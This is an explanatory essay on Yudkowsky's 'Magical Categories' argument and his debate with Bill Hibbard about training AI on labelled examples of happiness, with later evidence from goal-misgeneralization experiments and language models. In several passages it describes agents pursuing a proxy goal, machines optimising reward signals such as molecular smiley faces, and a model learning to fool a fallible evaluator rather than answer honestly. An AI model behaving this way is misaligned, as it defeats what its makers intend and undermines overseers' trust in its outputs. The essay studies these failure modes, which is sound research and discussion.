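# Yudkowsky's "Magical Categories" objection to learning human values from labelled examples

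## Hibbard's proposal and how the dispute began

*Magical Categories* is an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, posted on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in August 2008. It discusses the idea of making a powerful machine safe by showing it examples of what people call "happy" or "good", letting it learn the category, and having it pursue whatever fits. Yudkowsky argued that the machine may learn a different category from the one its makers meant, and that the difference may stay hidden until the machine is powerful enough to act on it.

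Yudkowsky directed the argument at Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In 2001 Hibbard had proposed training machines to recognise human happiness, then building this recognition into more capable machines as their values. Hibbard thought Yudkowsky had attacked a version of the idea too stupid for anyone to build. Their dispute is still relevant because developers now train language models partly by rewarding answers that a second network, trained on human judgements, scores highly.

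### Learning from examples and learning from reward

Suppose a grower wants a program that tells ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. Ripeness is hard to write down as rules, so she photographs a few hundred tomatoes and labels each picture "ripe" or "unripe". Each photograph with its label is a labelled example. Supervised learning means fitting a program to such examples. An algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers agree with hers, in the hope that it will also be right about tomatoes she never photographed. A program like this, which sorts items into categories, is called a classifier.

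If all the ripe tomatoes in the photographs were red and all the unripe ones green, then "ripe" and "red" fit the pictures equally well. They give different answers only for a variety that stays green when ripe. The category boundary is the line between what a category includes and what it excludes, for unseen cases as well as familiar ones. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one boundary over others that fit the same examples. A learner needs some inductive bias to do more than memorise the photographs.

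Reinforcement learning is training by reward. Suppose the grower builds a picking robot, gives it a point for every ripe tomato in the crate and takes a point away for every unripe one. The robot tries different movements without being shown the correct ones, and training strengthens whatever earned points. The grower can award the points herself or hand the job to her classifier, in which case the robot earns points for whatever the classifier labels "ripe". Hibbard had roughly this arrangement in mind, with human happiness in place of ripe tomatoes.

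### What Hibbard proposed in 2001

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) expected people to build intelligent machines within about a hundred years, and machines much more intelligent than people shortly afterwards. The best-known scheme for keeping such machines safe was the Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's 1942 fiction. These laws forbid a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm, require it to obey orders that don't conflict with that rule, and allow it to protect itself only when doing so breaks neither rule.

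Hibbard thought no set of laws could adequately constrain an AI's behaviour, because laws are ambiguous and somebody has to judge how they apply. He compared constraining behaviour by laws with trying to build intelligence from the hand-written rules of an expert system, an approach he thought had not worked, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". In a June 2006 email, he wrote that it is better to design an AI's motives so that they produce safe behaviour than to constrain the behaviour by rules.

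Hibbard based his alternative on how animals learn. Certain basic values, such as eating and avoiding pain, reinforce some of an animal's behaviours and discourage others, and in humans these values are called emotions. He argued that the designers of an intelligent machine should therefore choose its emotions, and he chose unconditional love for all humans. Engineers would first build "relatively simple machines" that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines learned into more complex machines as innate values, so that human happiness reinforces the complex machines' behaviour positively and human unhappiness reinforces it negatively.

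Hibbard's proposal was broader than the smiles that feature in most of Yudkowsky's later examples. Hibbard wanted to reward recognised happiness, for which a face is only one kind of evidence. He also wanted the machines to learn to predict future happiness and to treat the predictions as values, along with predicted measures of quality of life such as health and wealth. He anticipated some perverse results. If a machine's values were reduced to one number, such as average happiness, the deaths of unhappy people might raise its score, so he took as his model a mother who puts her energy where her children need it. A machine that valued human company might force itself on people, so he thought it should instead value their wanting to be with it. He also thought that machines should have no values in their own interest.

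Hibbard gave almost no detail about the recognition stage, and the dispute grew out of this omission. He did not explain who would choose the examples, how the learning would work, or how anyone would find out what the simple machines had actually learned before engineers made the result permanent.

### From mannequins to smiley faces

Yudkowsky and Hibbard were already arguing about reinforcement in December 2002 on SL4, a mailing list for people interested in superhuman intelligence. Yudkowsky objected that a simple goal system running on positive and negative reinforcement would "almost instantly short out" once it could modify itself. Hibbard (2002) replied that this assumed a poor learner, one without a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its actions. He repeated versions of this answer for years, arguing that a crude system might fail this way but a truly intelligent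 one would not.

The exchange that produced the central example began with a disagreement about politics. In May 2003, Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* criticized the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), where Yudkowsky worked. Hibbard objected mainly that the institute ignored the political process. He argued that corporations and governments would own the most powerful AIs and that, unless a public movement forced regulation on them, corporations would give their AIs the goal of profit and governments would give theirs the goal of political and military power. He also complained that the guidelines did not rigorously define words such as "good" and "valid".

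Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation. On 29 May Hibbard posted a first attempt. It required any learning machine above a certain speed, which he guessed to be 10^15 operations per second, to have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value. Supervised learning on faces, voices and body language, "as trained by human behavior experts", would produce the algorithm that determined what counted as happiness.

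Yudkowsky replied the same day that "euphoride", evidently a bliss drug, would satisfy this definition, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He added that the system would appear to work for as long as it lacked the physical ability to replace humans with the mannequins. The mannequins are a better example than the smiley faces that later became famous, because a mannequin can have a face, a voice and a posture, which are all three parts of Hibbard's definition. A smiley face has at most one of them.

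Hibbard answered on 30 May that intelligence is essentially a simulation model of the world, which a mind uses to predict how its behaviour will affect its values in the long term. He argued that such a mind would come to equate human happiness with a loving family life, food and shelter, freedom, friends and a meaningful vocation, and unhappiness with loneliness, poor health and drug addiction. He compared this to a baby, who first loves its mother for touch, warmth and milk, and connects those simple values to a rich picture of her as it learns. He also said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice was a simple value for him, yet his model of the world never suggested drugging her or replacing her with "a doll and a tape recording". His reply depends on a machine elaborating its starting values much as a child does. He asserted that any truly intelligent AI would do so, but all his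 examples were human.

He did change the design, though. In a paper for a 2004 symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Hibbard, in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, noted that supervised learning could produce a "static" ability to recognise humans and their happiness, but judged it safer, in a changing world, to keep that ability learning. He described two sets of processes running side by side:

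- One set learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and agreement from the humans it currently recognises reinforces what it learns.
- The other set learns how to act in the world, and human happiness, as the recognition processes currently define it, reinforces its behaviour.

Hibbard added weights to the scheme. Long-term happiness should count heavily relative to immediate pleasure, and unhappiness should probably count much more than happiness. People who had died might stay in the sum at the maximally unhappy value, so that a machine could gain nothing by killing unhappy people. In the revision, agreement among the people whom the recogniser already counts as human corrects the recogniser, so an error about who is human would also be an error about whose corrections to accept.

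In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), his chapter for the Oxford University Press collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He quoted the 2001 paragraph about hard-wired happiness as an example of technical failure, meaning code that doesn't do what its programmer believes it does. Alongside it he told a story about an army neural network that was meant to find tanks but learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. He then asked whether the galaxy would end up "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces" if an AI hard-wired in this way had the power to do it.

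Hibbard objected by email on 5 June, and he and Yudkowsky exchanged long messages until 15 June. Hibbard also posted a public page, *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard 2006), accusing Yudkowsky of a "preference for drama over reason" for imagining a machine that could control the galaxy but could not tell a smiley face from a human one. Two years later, in *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky analysed one sentence from Hibbard's first email, about not assuming "such a poor implementation", and argued that telling two things apart is a different task from sorting them the way a person would want.

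### Whether Yudkowsky quoted him fairly

In the June 2006 correspondence, Hibbard complained that he had already replaced the idea Yudkowsky was criticising, and asked him to address the 2004 paper instead. On 7 June he wrote that he did "repudiate" his 2001 statement that recognition of humans and their emotions should be hard-wired. Hibbard argued that if Yudkowsky saw no difference between the old design and the new one, he would lose nothing by using the new one, and his demonstration would be stronger. Hibbard listed six conditions for a fair test case, including that the machine recognises people's emotions as accurately as any human does and keeps relearning as humans change.

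Hibbard gave up less than the word "repudiate" suggests. He still held that collective long-term human happiness should be the basic value of a superintelligent machine. He was not sure that hard-wired recognition would end badly, since the machine might see that people would be happier in other physical forms and modify itself to keep recognising them. He preferred continual learning because humans might change. He did not concede Yudkowsky's objection, which was that the original learning might have drawn the boundary in the wrong place. Yudkowsky noticed this and remarked that Hibbard did not seem alarmed. Hibbard replied that the newer ideas were "more likely" to produce a friendly AI, and that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 text.

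Yudkowsky gave several reasons for keeping the old quotation. The editors of the book had asked him to quote specific people who held the views he was attacking. He had encountered most of those views in conversation or on mailing lists, and he thought it wrong to hold an email written in half an hour to the standard of a published paper. The 2001 paragraph also introduced the whole idea to an outsider in a few lines, which nothing in the 2004 paper did. He compared the case with *Creating Friendly AI*, an early work of his own that he had since abandoned. He said he would not enjoy seeing it used as an example of what not to do, but he could not justly prevent this if the critic made clear that Yudkowsky had moved on.

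Yudkowsky's main reason was that the revised design had the same fault. If smiley faces could pass for happiness in the old design, he wrote on 12 June, then tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" could pass for human agreement in the new one. He dismissed Hibbard's six conditions as "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". He offered a footnote mentioning the 2004 design and linking to Hibbard's reply, which Hibbard accepted without much enthusiasm. A later version of the chapter includes the footnote.

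Yudkowsky was almost certainly wrong to describe Hibbard's piece as peer-reviewed. He told Hibbard that he had singled him out because the passage appeared in "a peer-reviewed AI journal", and in 2008 he again called the journal peer-reviewed, as proof that he was not attacking a straw man. The piece ran in *Computer Graphics*, the magazine of the computing society SIGGRAPH, and Hibbard opened it with the words "This column is about machine intelligence rather than visualization." He explained that he had changed the subject because a recent conference talk had been popular, described the text as a summary of a book draft, and invited comments. Nothing in it suggests that it was peer-reviewed. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard admitted a different flaw in the design, but still called the piece a column and its technical solution informal. However, he had not corrected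 Yudkowsky in the 2006 emails, where he called it a "paper" himself.

The mistake weakens Yudkowsky's stated reason for choosing that text, but the proposal he criticized wasn't a straw man. Hibbard published a book on the subject in 2002, put the same idea into a draft law in 2003 and defended most of it in 2006. He has a better grievance about the blog post, in which Yudkowsky mentioned the 2004 revision only near the end and left out that Hibbard had disowned hard-wired recognition. The sentence Yudkowsky dissected also came from an email, and two years earlier he had said that people don't expect that kind of writing to meet the standards of a journal. But Hibbard had put the correspondence on his own website by the time of the post.

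## Why labelled examples do not settle where a category ends

### The tank detector

*Magical Categories* opens its argument with a longer version of the tank story from Yudkowsky's book chapter. The US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each set. It then correctly sorted all 100 photographs they had held back. In the Pentagon's own tests, however, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

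The researchers in the story tested their network on half the photographs, which they had held back from training. This is the standard way to catch a network that has only memorised its examples. But the held-back photographs had the same flaw as the others, so the test could not expose it. Yudkowsky argued more generally that past success gives no statistical guarantee once the new cases come from even a slightly different context. He thought the problem solvable but "unpatchable", meaning no small fix would remove it.

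The story is probably false. Yudkowsky said he had met several versions of it and had never found an original source. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions, which differ on the decade, whose tanks they were, and whether the network had picked up on clouds, shadows or how the film was developed. None can be traced to a primary source, and Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus already called the story a "legend" in 1992.

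The most likely origin of the tank story is a question from the audience at a talk. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin told Yudkowsky by email that, about fifty years earlier, he had heard a talk in Los Angeles on a network that detected tanks, and had suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have tested his guess. The talk may have been about the work of Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published a tank-recognition system in 1964. Kanal remembered it working well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Early in the project, researchers had also considered a processing step that removes overall brightness from an image.

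### The agent that ignored the coin

Reinforcement learning provides a well-documented case of the same failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The experiment is early and used small networks, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses it to explain how a system can learn the wrong goal.

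The player in CoinRun starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. The researchers trained their agents on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The agents became good at the game. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before.

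The rewards contained no mistakes, but "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earned the same score on every training level, and the agents learned to do the second. Each agent's network had one part that chose moves and another that estimated future reward, and no single goal fitted both. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it 114 times out of 114, although the estimates were highest just before the wall. The moves fitted "go right", while the estimates fitted "reach the wall". Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to the estimates.

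These agents missed the coin less often than one might assume, because an agent that runs to the right will often hit it by accident. In a later repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin on 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for the baseline agent. The small difference could be due to better dodging. A training method meant to fix the problem raised the figure to 65.42%.

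Varied examples work better. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. When Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, let the coin appear anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, their agent learned to find coins anywhere. This fix is easy for someone who already knows which two goals the examples need to distinguish.

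*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows when training levels that separate the intended goal from the wrong one are too rare to help. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, these levels make up a share α of the training levels, and training stops once the average score is within ε of the best possible. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 point on each separating level and nothing elsewhere, so its average loss is at most α. If α is at most ε, training can end with that agent.

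Researchers have also tested methods in which a second program keeps looking for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. This finds levels that separate the intended goal from the learned one without anyone having to think of them. These methods reduced the failure but did not always remove it. However, they need a correct reward on whatever strange levels turn up, which is easy to supply when the goal is to reach a coin and much harder when the goal is happiness.

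### Counting the categories that fit

Yudkowsky next counted how many categories fit a given set of labels. If an image has four pixels, each black or white, there are 2^4 = 16 possible images. A category includes or excludes each image, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible categories. If eight of the images are labelled, each of the other eight could still be in or out, which leaves 2^8 = 256 categories that agree with every label.

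Each unlabelled image belongs to exactly 128 of the 256 categories, so a learner that treated all categories alike would have no reason to guess either way. Labelling one would halve the number of possible categories but give no information about the other seven unlabelled images. The learner could identify the right category only after seeing all sixteen labels, when there would be nothing left to predict.

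LessWrong's *superexponential conceptspace* page explains that things with n yes-or-no properties have 2^n possible descriptions and 2^(2^n) possible categories. Yudkowsky had made this point earlier in 2008, in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*. In *Magical Categories* he applied it to black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. Each image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) possible categories. Any realistic number of labels would leave an enormous number of categories that fit them. He concluded that supervised learning is "almost entirely a matter of inductive bias".

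The arithmetic correctly shows that labels alone cannot pick the category, but it does not show that a learner will pick a bad one, because no useful learner treats all categories alike. Nearly all of those 2^(2^65,536) categories are patternless lists that no network would ever settle on, which is partly why later critics say that counting arguments fail for deep networks. Whether the learner picks a bad category depends on which of the few orderly ones it tends to pick.

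### Two ways to sort a smiley face

Yudkowsky's own example needs only two orderly categories. An AI trains on eleven labelled items: three smiles marked positive, and four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car marked negative. It then grows into a superintelligence and meets eleven new items, two of which are molecular smiley faces. Here are two ways it could sort everything:

| Items | Training label | "A smiling person" | "Anything smile-shaped" |
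|---|---|---|---|
| 3 smiles | positive | in | in |
| 4 frowns, 2 cats, a boat, a car | negative | out | out |
| 1 new smile | none | in | in |
| 2 new frowns, 2 new cats, 2 galaxies, 2 nanofactories | none | out | out |
| 2 molecular smiley faces | none | out | in |

Both columns match all eleven labels. In fact, the labels exclude none of the 2^11 = 2,048 ways to sort the new items. The examples don't determine which way the AI will choose or which way is correct. Yudkowsky said that the first depends on how the AI generalises and the second on what its makers want.

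When Yudkowsky first sent Hibbard this example in 2006, he used dogs instead of frowns as the negative examples, so "anything with a human face" would also have fitted the labels. The frowns rule out that category, but one that includes smiley faces still fits. Someone could rule that out too by adding smiley faces labelled negative, but only after thinking of them.

Researchers have since run experiments very like this one. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted all one million training strings. One accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to nest properly. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested the networks on strings such as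 ")(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order.

Some networks were counting and others were checking the nesting, while a few judged the new strings by their first symbol alone. One-layer networks never learned nesting, but two- and three-layer networks could learn either counting or nesting, depending on the training settings and the random seed. A common setting that discourages large internal numbers pushed two-layer networks towards nesting and three-layer networks towards counting, so even assuming that the learner prefers the simplest rule would not have predicted the outcome.

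These results support Yudkowsky on the main point, since the examples did not determine which category the networks learned. They also show that the enormous number of possible categories matters little, because the networks clustered around two sensible rules and one crude shortcut instead of scattering across all the categories that fit the examples.

Even when the learner and the examples stay the same, chance can strongly affect performance on unfamiliar data. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, trained a speech recogniser six times from the same starting point on the same recordings, changing only the random seed, which affects things like the order of the examples. On new recordings of the familiar kind, the six error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On a different collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points,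 and a developer who had used the usual test and chosen the run that did best on the familiar kind of recording would have chosen the one that did worst here.

Inductive bias can be consistent and still hard to predict. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, then gave them pairs of objects they had not had to choose between in training. Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the others, and shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found that colour mattered more in a different maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, their agent, which had been trained on a yellow line, chose the gem 89% of the time.

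### Hibbard's two replies

Hibbard thought the smiley-face scenario contradicted itself, because it made the same machine both brilliant and stupid. He added that even simple neural networks can, with training, learn to tell human smiles from smiley faces. He called the tank detector a failure of intelligence and objected to using it as evidence about machines that had succeeded at intelligence.

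Yudkowsky answered that telling things apart is different from classifying them. A program can tell two photographs apart by checking whether their pixels are identical. To classify them, it has to group the photographs that belong together, and no tag in a picture shows which group it belongs to. In one of the 2006 emails that Hibbard put online, Yudkowsky reversed the tank story. If the researchers had wanted a weather detector, but the same photographs and labels had produced a network that detected tanks, they would have thought that network stupid too.

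Yudkowsky has the stronger argument in this exchange, at least against the hard-wired design of 2001. A machine built that way could, without contradiction, know that a smiley face is not a person and still get its reward from smiley faces, much as people know that a sweetener contains no sugar and still enjoy the taste.

But CoinRun is poor evidence for a machine of this kind. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, investigated why a CoinRun agent was so slow to ask for help, and their results suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, the agent did not notice the coin and then choose something else, and Hibbard could fairly call this a failure of intelligence. Yudkowsky also went too far when he told Hibbard that a neural network "the size of a planet" would have failed in the same way on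 the tank photographs. The bracket experiment shows that changing a network's depth can change the rule it learns, so a much larger network might or might not have failed.

Hibbard's other reply is stronger. He wrote on 15 June 2006 that people agree about most classifications and rely on this agreement to understand each other. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to agree with human classifications if it is rewarded for doing so. He allowed for ambiguous cases and minor disputes, but he saw "pretty unanimous consensus" about what counts as human, which excludes a molecular smiley face. He also accepted Yudkowsky's suggestion that the aim should be to "classify in the same way humans do".

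Hibbard at least identifies the right target. A machine that can keep asking people is also much more likely to learn it than one with eleven fixed labels, provided it asks about smiley faces before it starts making them. His reason for expecting success is weaker. He argued that because humans learn by reinforcement and end up agreeing, a machine that learns the same way should end up within the same range. But humans also have similar brains and upbringings. The Dreyfuses had already drawn this conclusion from the tank story in 1992, when they wrote that a network would have to share the brain's architecture and socialisation, among other things, to generalise as people do.

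The machine must also learn agreement with humans from examples. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalises the difficulty. If training rewards an agent according to an evaluator who can make mistakes, the agent may learn to simulate the evaluator rather than to be honest, even if the evaluator made no mistakes during training. Such an agent would do what Hibbard wants where people judge correctly, but not where something could fool them.

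### Categories that depend on values

The consensus reply assumes that people already have a boundary for the machine to find. Yudkowsky doubted this for the categories that matter most. He argued that when you see a molecular smiley face, you know at once that it shouldn't count as a smile, but only because you know what you want the AI to do. He called such a category unnatural, meaning that its boundary "depends sensitively on your complicated values". If you were sorting artworks, you would count the Mona Lisa as smiling, even though she is a painting. The same person can therefore draw the boundary of "smile" differently for different purposes, and the label "smile" does not record which purpose they had in mind.

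New technology makes this worse. Terri Schiavo was an American woman in a vegetative state whose husband and parents fought in court for years over whether to remove her feeding tube. Yudkowsky imagined training an AI on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece, then asking it whether ending her life support would be murder. Nobody in ancient Greece lived on life support with a badly damaged brain. The people labelling the pictures would never have had to consider the questions her case raises, so those questions could not have influenced the labels, and the AI could not infer them from the labels.

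A few extra levels were enough to teach the agents about coins, whereas more pictures of ancient Greeks would not help with the Schiavo case. The example works against a learner that has only the pictures and their labels, but it is much weaker against one that has also read what people have written about medicine, death and murder. The case also counts against Hibbard, however the machine learns. People who knew the facts still disagreed, so there was no consensus for a machine to match.

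Yudkowsky thought that Hibbard had made two errors, both of which came from treating a human way of thinking as universal:

- He had underestimated how complicated a concept is when people develop it for the sake of something they value. The values and moral reasoning that settle a strange case work in the background, so the answer just seems obvious. People also don't generate most of the strange cases, so they never notice what their concept would need in order to handle them.
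- He had been guilty of "anthropomorphic optimism". Hibbard used his own intelligence to find plans that he would like. Counting molecular smiley faces as smiles would be a terrible plan by his standards, so he could not believe that a superintelligence would do it.

The first is a real difficulty for anyone who wants to teach a machine by example. The second is a guess about Hibbard's psychology, and not a very fair one, because Hibbard had given a reason for his confidence, an argument from consensus. Yudkowsky leaves that argument out of the post. He links to the correspondence and tells readers, "You already got the important parts."

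A "magical category" is a simple word, such as "happy" or "good", that somebody expects to be all that a safe AI design needs. The plan is to train a network on examples of good and bad things, then attach the resulting classifier to a powerful planner. Yudkowsky compared this to making a chess player by training a network on winning and losing sequences of moves, which he said had turned out not to be so easy. The comparison is weaker now, because in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by training a network on games against itself and using it to guide a search. But AlphaZero could rely on the rules of chess to determine who had won, however strange the position, and there are no such rules for what is good.

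For this reason Yudkowsky described the problem as one of communication. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, replied below the post that forming reliable deep abstractions may be the key to intelligence, which would make the message easier to convey. Yudkowsky thought that people could not yet convey all of it, because they have not imagined most of the borderline cases that could arise in the future and would have to argue about what is right before they could label them. Separately, he worried that even a machine with a perfect concept of a smile might mass-produce copied faces.

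## Whether a capable learner acquires human moral categories

### Legg's case for learned concepts

Shane Legg agreed with Yudkowsky that an AI should not maximise happy faces, because that goal is too shallow to capture what its makers want. But he did not think a superintelligent machine would adopt that goal by mistake. He believed that intelligence requires good abstractions, so such a machine could tell a smiling face from a happy person. In his view, it would fill the world with happy faces only if someone had given it that goal.

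Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this counted against Hibbard's plan, because such a machine would keep pursuing the faces that earned its reward. He also denied that each thing has one correct abstraction. An apple is red, a product of evolution, and something people buy and sell, and which description is useful depends on what you are trying to do.

Legg thought that some ways of grouping things are useful for almost any goal. He had formed the idea of a solid object before he knew the words for it, because his surroundings were full of solid objects. He thought an intelligent machine should likewise pick up the main regularities around it, even before it has any use for them. Researchers now call such a concept a natural abstraction, meaning one that many different learners would form because it summarises real structure in the world.

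Legg argued that the tank detector failed because it was trained from scratch on a few examples that all shared the same bias. He expected a superintelligent machine to learn from vast amounts of varied information and so form good models of happiness, wisdom and kindness, even though people struggle to define them. Its makers could then open up its "brain", find these concepts and make them its goals. He suspected that this would not be very hard.

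This plan avoids much of the difficulty in Hibbard's because the machine would already have the concept of "happiness". Its makers would only need to find that concept, not teach all of it through labelled faces and voices.

### Poison and the locked safe

Yudkowsky accepted that some concepts help any mind predict the world, but he doubted that "right" was one of them. He used poisons to explain why. If you sorted substances by their physical properties, the poisons would not form a neat group, because they share an effect on the human body, and the body is very complicated. A machine could still learn which substances are poisonous from experiments showing which ones kill people.

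Yudkowsky thought the boundary of "right" similarly depends on human morality, which is also very complicated. But here a machine can observe only what people approve of, and people also approve of cocaine and of arguments whose flaws they haven't noticed. A machine trained to predict approval would make worse predictions if it excluded these cases.

Legg answered that he had never seen hemlock but knew it was poisonous, because he had heard how Socrates died. He argued that a machine could learn about right and wrong in the same way, from what people say. Moral judgements come up in soap operas, political debates and phone calls from friends after a breakup, and much of human behaviour makes no sense without them. Legg concluded that human morality is a natural category for any machine surrounded by people, whether its goal is to help them or get rid of them. He added that a machine could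 understand human morality without adopting it.

In Yudkowsky's last example, Bob believes that a locked safe contains a diamond, but he cannot open it. Anyone who wants to predict or manipulate Bob needs to know what he believes, not whether the diamond is there. Yudkowsky compared the diamond to what is really right, by which he meant roughly what people would conclude if they knew all the facts and could think for as long as they liked. People have no direct access to those conclusions, so an unfriendly machine could predict their behaviour without working them out.

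Legg had limited his claim to human morality "as it currently is", and that claim was right. Yudkowsky himself expected a superintelligence to model people's moral reasoning very accurately. They still disagreed about whether a machine would have any reason to do more than model it.

The comparison with the safe is misleading in one respect, because the diamond never affects Bob, whereas people do sometimes learn new facts, think again and change their minds. In a later discussion on LessWrong, a commenter pointed out that knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps you predict the mistakes students will make. Yudkowsky had allowed for this, but only if moral progress happened fast enough to matter before the machine wiped people out. His argument is therefore strongest against a machine that needs to manipulate people only for a short time, and weaker against one trained on centuries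 of moral argument, although even those centuries contain only the reflection that people actually did.

He also came closer to Legg by conceding that a machine could learn most of what it needed by observing people, and that the remaining step, from how they reason to how they would ideally reason, might be short enough for programmers to specify.

### What deep networks changed

Sixteen years after the post appeared, a reader pointed out that Yudkowsky's joke about training a network to play chess had come true. The reader said that language models now learn chess from game records and that Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, now uses a neural network, though it is trained on board positions rather than sequences of moves.

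The reader did not think this affected Yudkowsky's main point. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed and replied that the simple words Yudkowsky had called magical categories had turned out to work.

In another discussion, one of Yudkowsky's defenders said that a network alone was not enough, because DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had relied heavily on search. But DeepMind had also tested one of AlphaGo's networks without any search. That network, which had learned from human games and then improved by playing against itself, won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations for each move. Networks can generalise from games they have seen to games they haven't, much better than the joke implied.

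Turner also thought that Yudkowsky's enormous count of possible categories had misled him about inductive bias. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* explains the flaw in this kind of reasoning. There are many more ways for a network to memorise its examples than to generalise from them, because a network that memorises can do almost anything on new data, while one that generalises has to do something fairly specific. Someone who simply counted the ways would therefore expect networks to memorise. Before deep learning, people commonly expected this of networks with more parameters than examples, but in practice such networks often generalise well. The essay is mainly about whether future AIs will scheme against people, but the same objection applies to learned categories.

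Yudkowsky and his critics agree that whether a capable learner acquires human moral categories depends on its inductive bias. They disagree about how well the bias of real networks suits learning those categories, and the evidence since 2008 mostly supports the critics.

Training can also improve a network's inductive bias. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) describes a network that could learn formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, from a few examples. The researchers had first used meta-learning, which means training a network on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning new ones. A language model trained on a large part of what people have written may similarly have picked up a tendency to group things as people do. If so, it would learn much more from a few labelled examples than an untrained network would,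 as Legg expected.

A bias that usually works can still fail in the cases that matter. Two language models can assign almost the same probabilities to ordinary text, and so get almost the same test scores, yet behave differently when extending a rule to unfamiliar strings. The small networks trained on brackets showed much the same pattern. One critic of the counting argument, who still thinks alignment is hard, suggested that networks favour simple functions and so don't behave chaotically, but that the real problem may simply be that nobody knows which training data would produce the behaviour we want.

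### A language model and the molecular smiley

Turner also bet that a language model would not make the mistake Yudkowsky had described. He asked one about the molecular smiley face, and it answered correctly.

Another commenter, Paul Crowley, replied that this was what Yudkowsky would have predicted. Developers had trained the model to produce answers that human raters score highly, not to maximise smiley faces, and raters obviously prefer the right answer to this question. In Crowley's view, the model did well on the measure it was trained on because it was not powerful enough to interfere with how people scored it.

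Other commenters raised two objections to this:

- Crowley had assumed that the model was trying to get high scores. Turner has argued at length that current training may not produce systems that want reward. Training may instead give them habits that happened to earn reward, much as evolution gave people a taste for sugar without giving them a wish to have more descendants.
- "Answers that people rate highly" is itself a complicated category that depends on human values. If such categories are as hard to convey as the post implied, the model should have learned some distorted version of it and behaved strangely in new situations. It could hardly have learned what raters like without also learning what they count as a smile.

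A commenter replied to the second objection that failing to work out what people like would show a lack of ability, and that Yudkowsky had never expected a powerful AI to lack that ability. This fairly describes what he told Legg, but it fits the post less well, because there he treated the problem as one of communication.

Turner's test is weak evidence because the molecular smiley is a famous example, and a model trained on internet text has probably read that it should not count. A new borderline case would be a better test. Still, the correct answer shows that a system can now learn this boundary from human writing, without anyone photographing and labelling a molecular smiley.

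### Barnett's argument about GPT-4

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the AI trends group Epoch AI, argued the case against Yudkowsky more carefully. He accepted that nobody at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of human values, and he did not claim that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, cared about them.

Barnett focused on value identification, the problem of obtaining a usable function that separates outcomes people value from those they do not. A machine that understood human values might not provide such a function, because it could lie or say nothing when asked. But anyone could ask GPT-4 an ethical question and usually get a reasonable answer. It also tended to do what people meant, even when their literal words implied something else. Barnett thought GPT-4 was on the way to solving value identification about as well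 as an ordinary person could.

Barnett argued that the institute had expected this to be hard. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, which he called "pretty realistic" as fiction about AI goes. He thought that choosing the right objective and getting the AI to pursue it were separate tasks, and that both were critical. Yudkowsky had similarly written about a person who wishes for their mother to be far from the middle of a burning building but forgets to ask that she arrive unharmed. Barnett pointed out that a system such as GPT-4 would understand what this person wanted.

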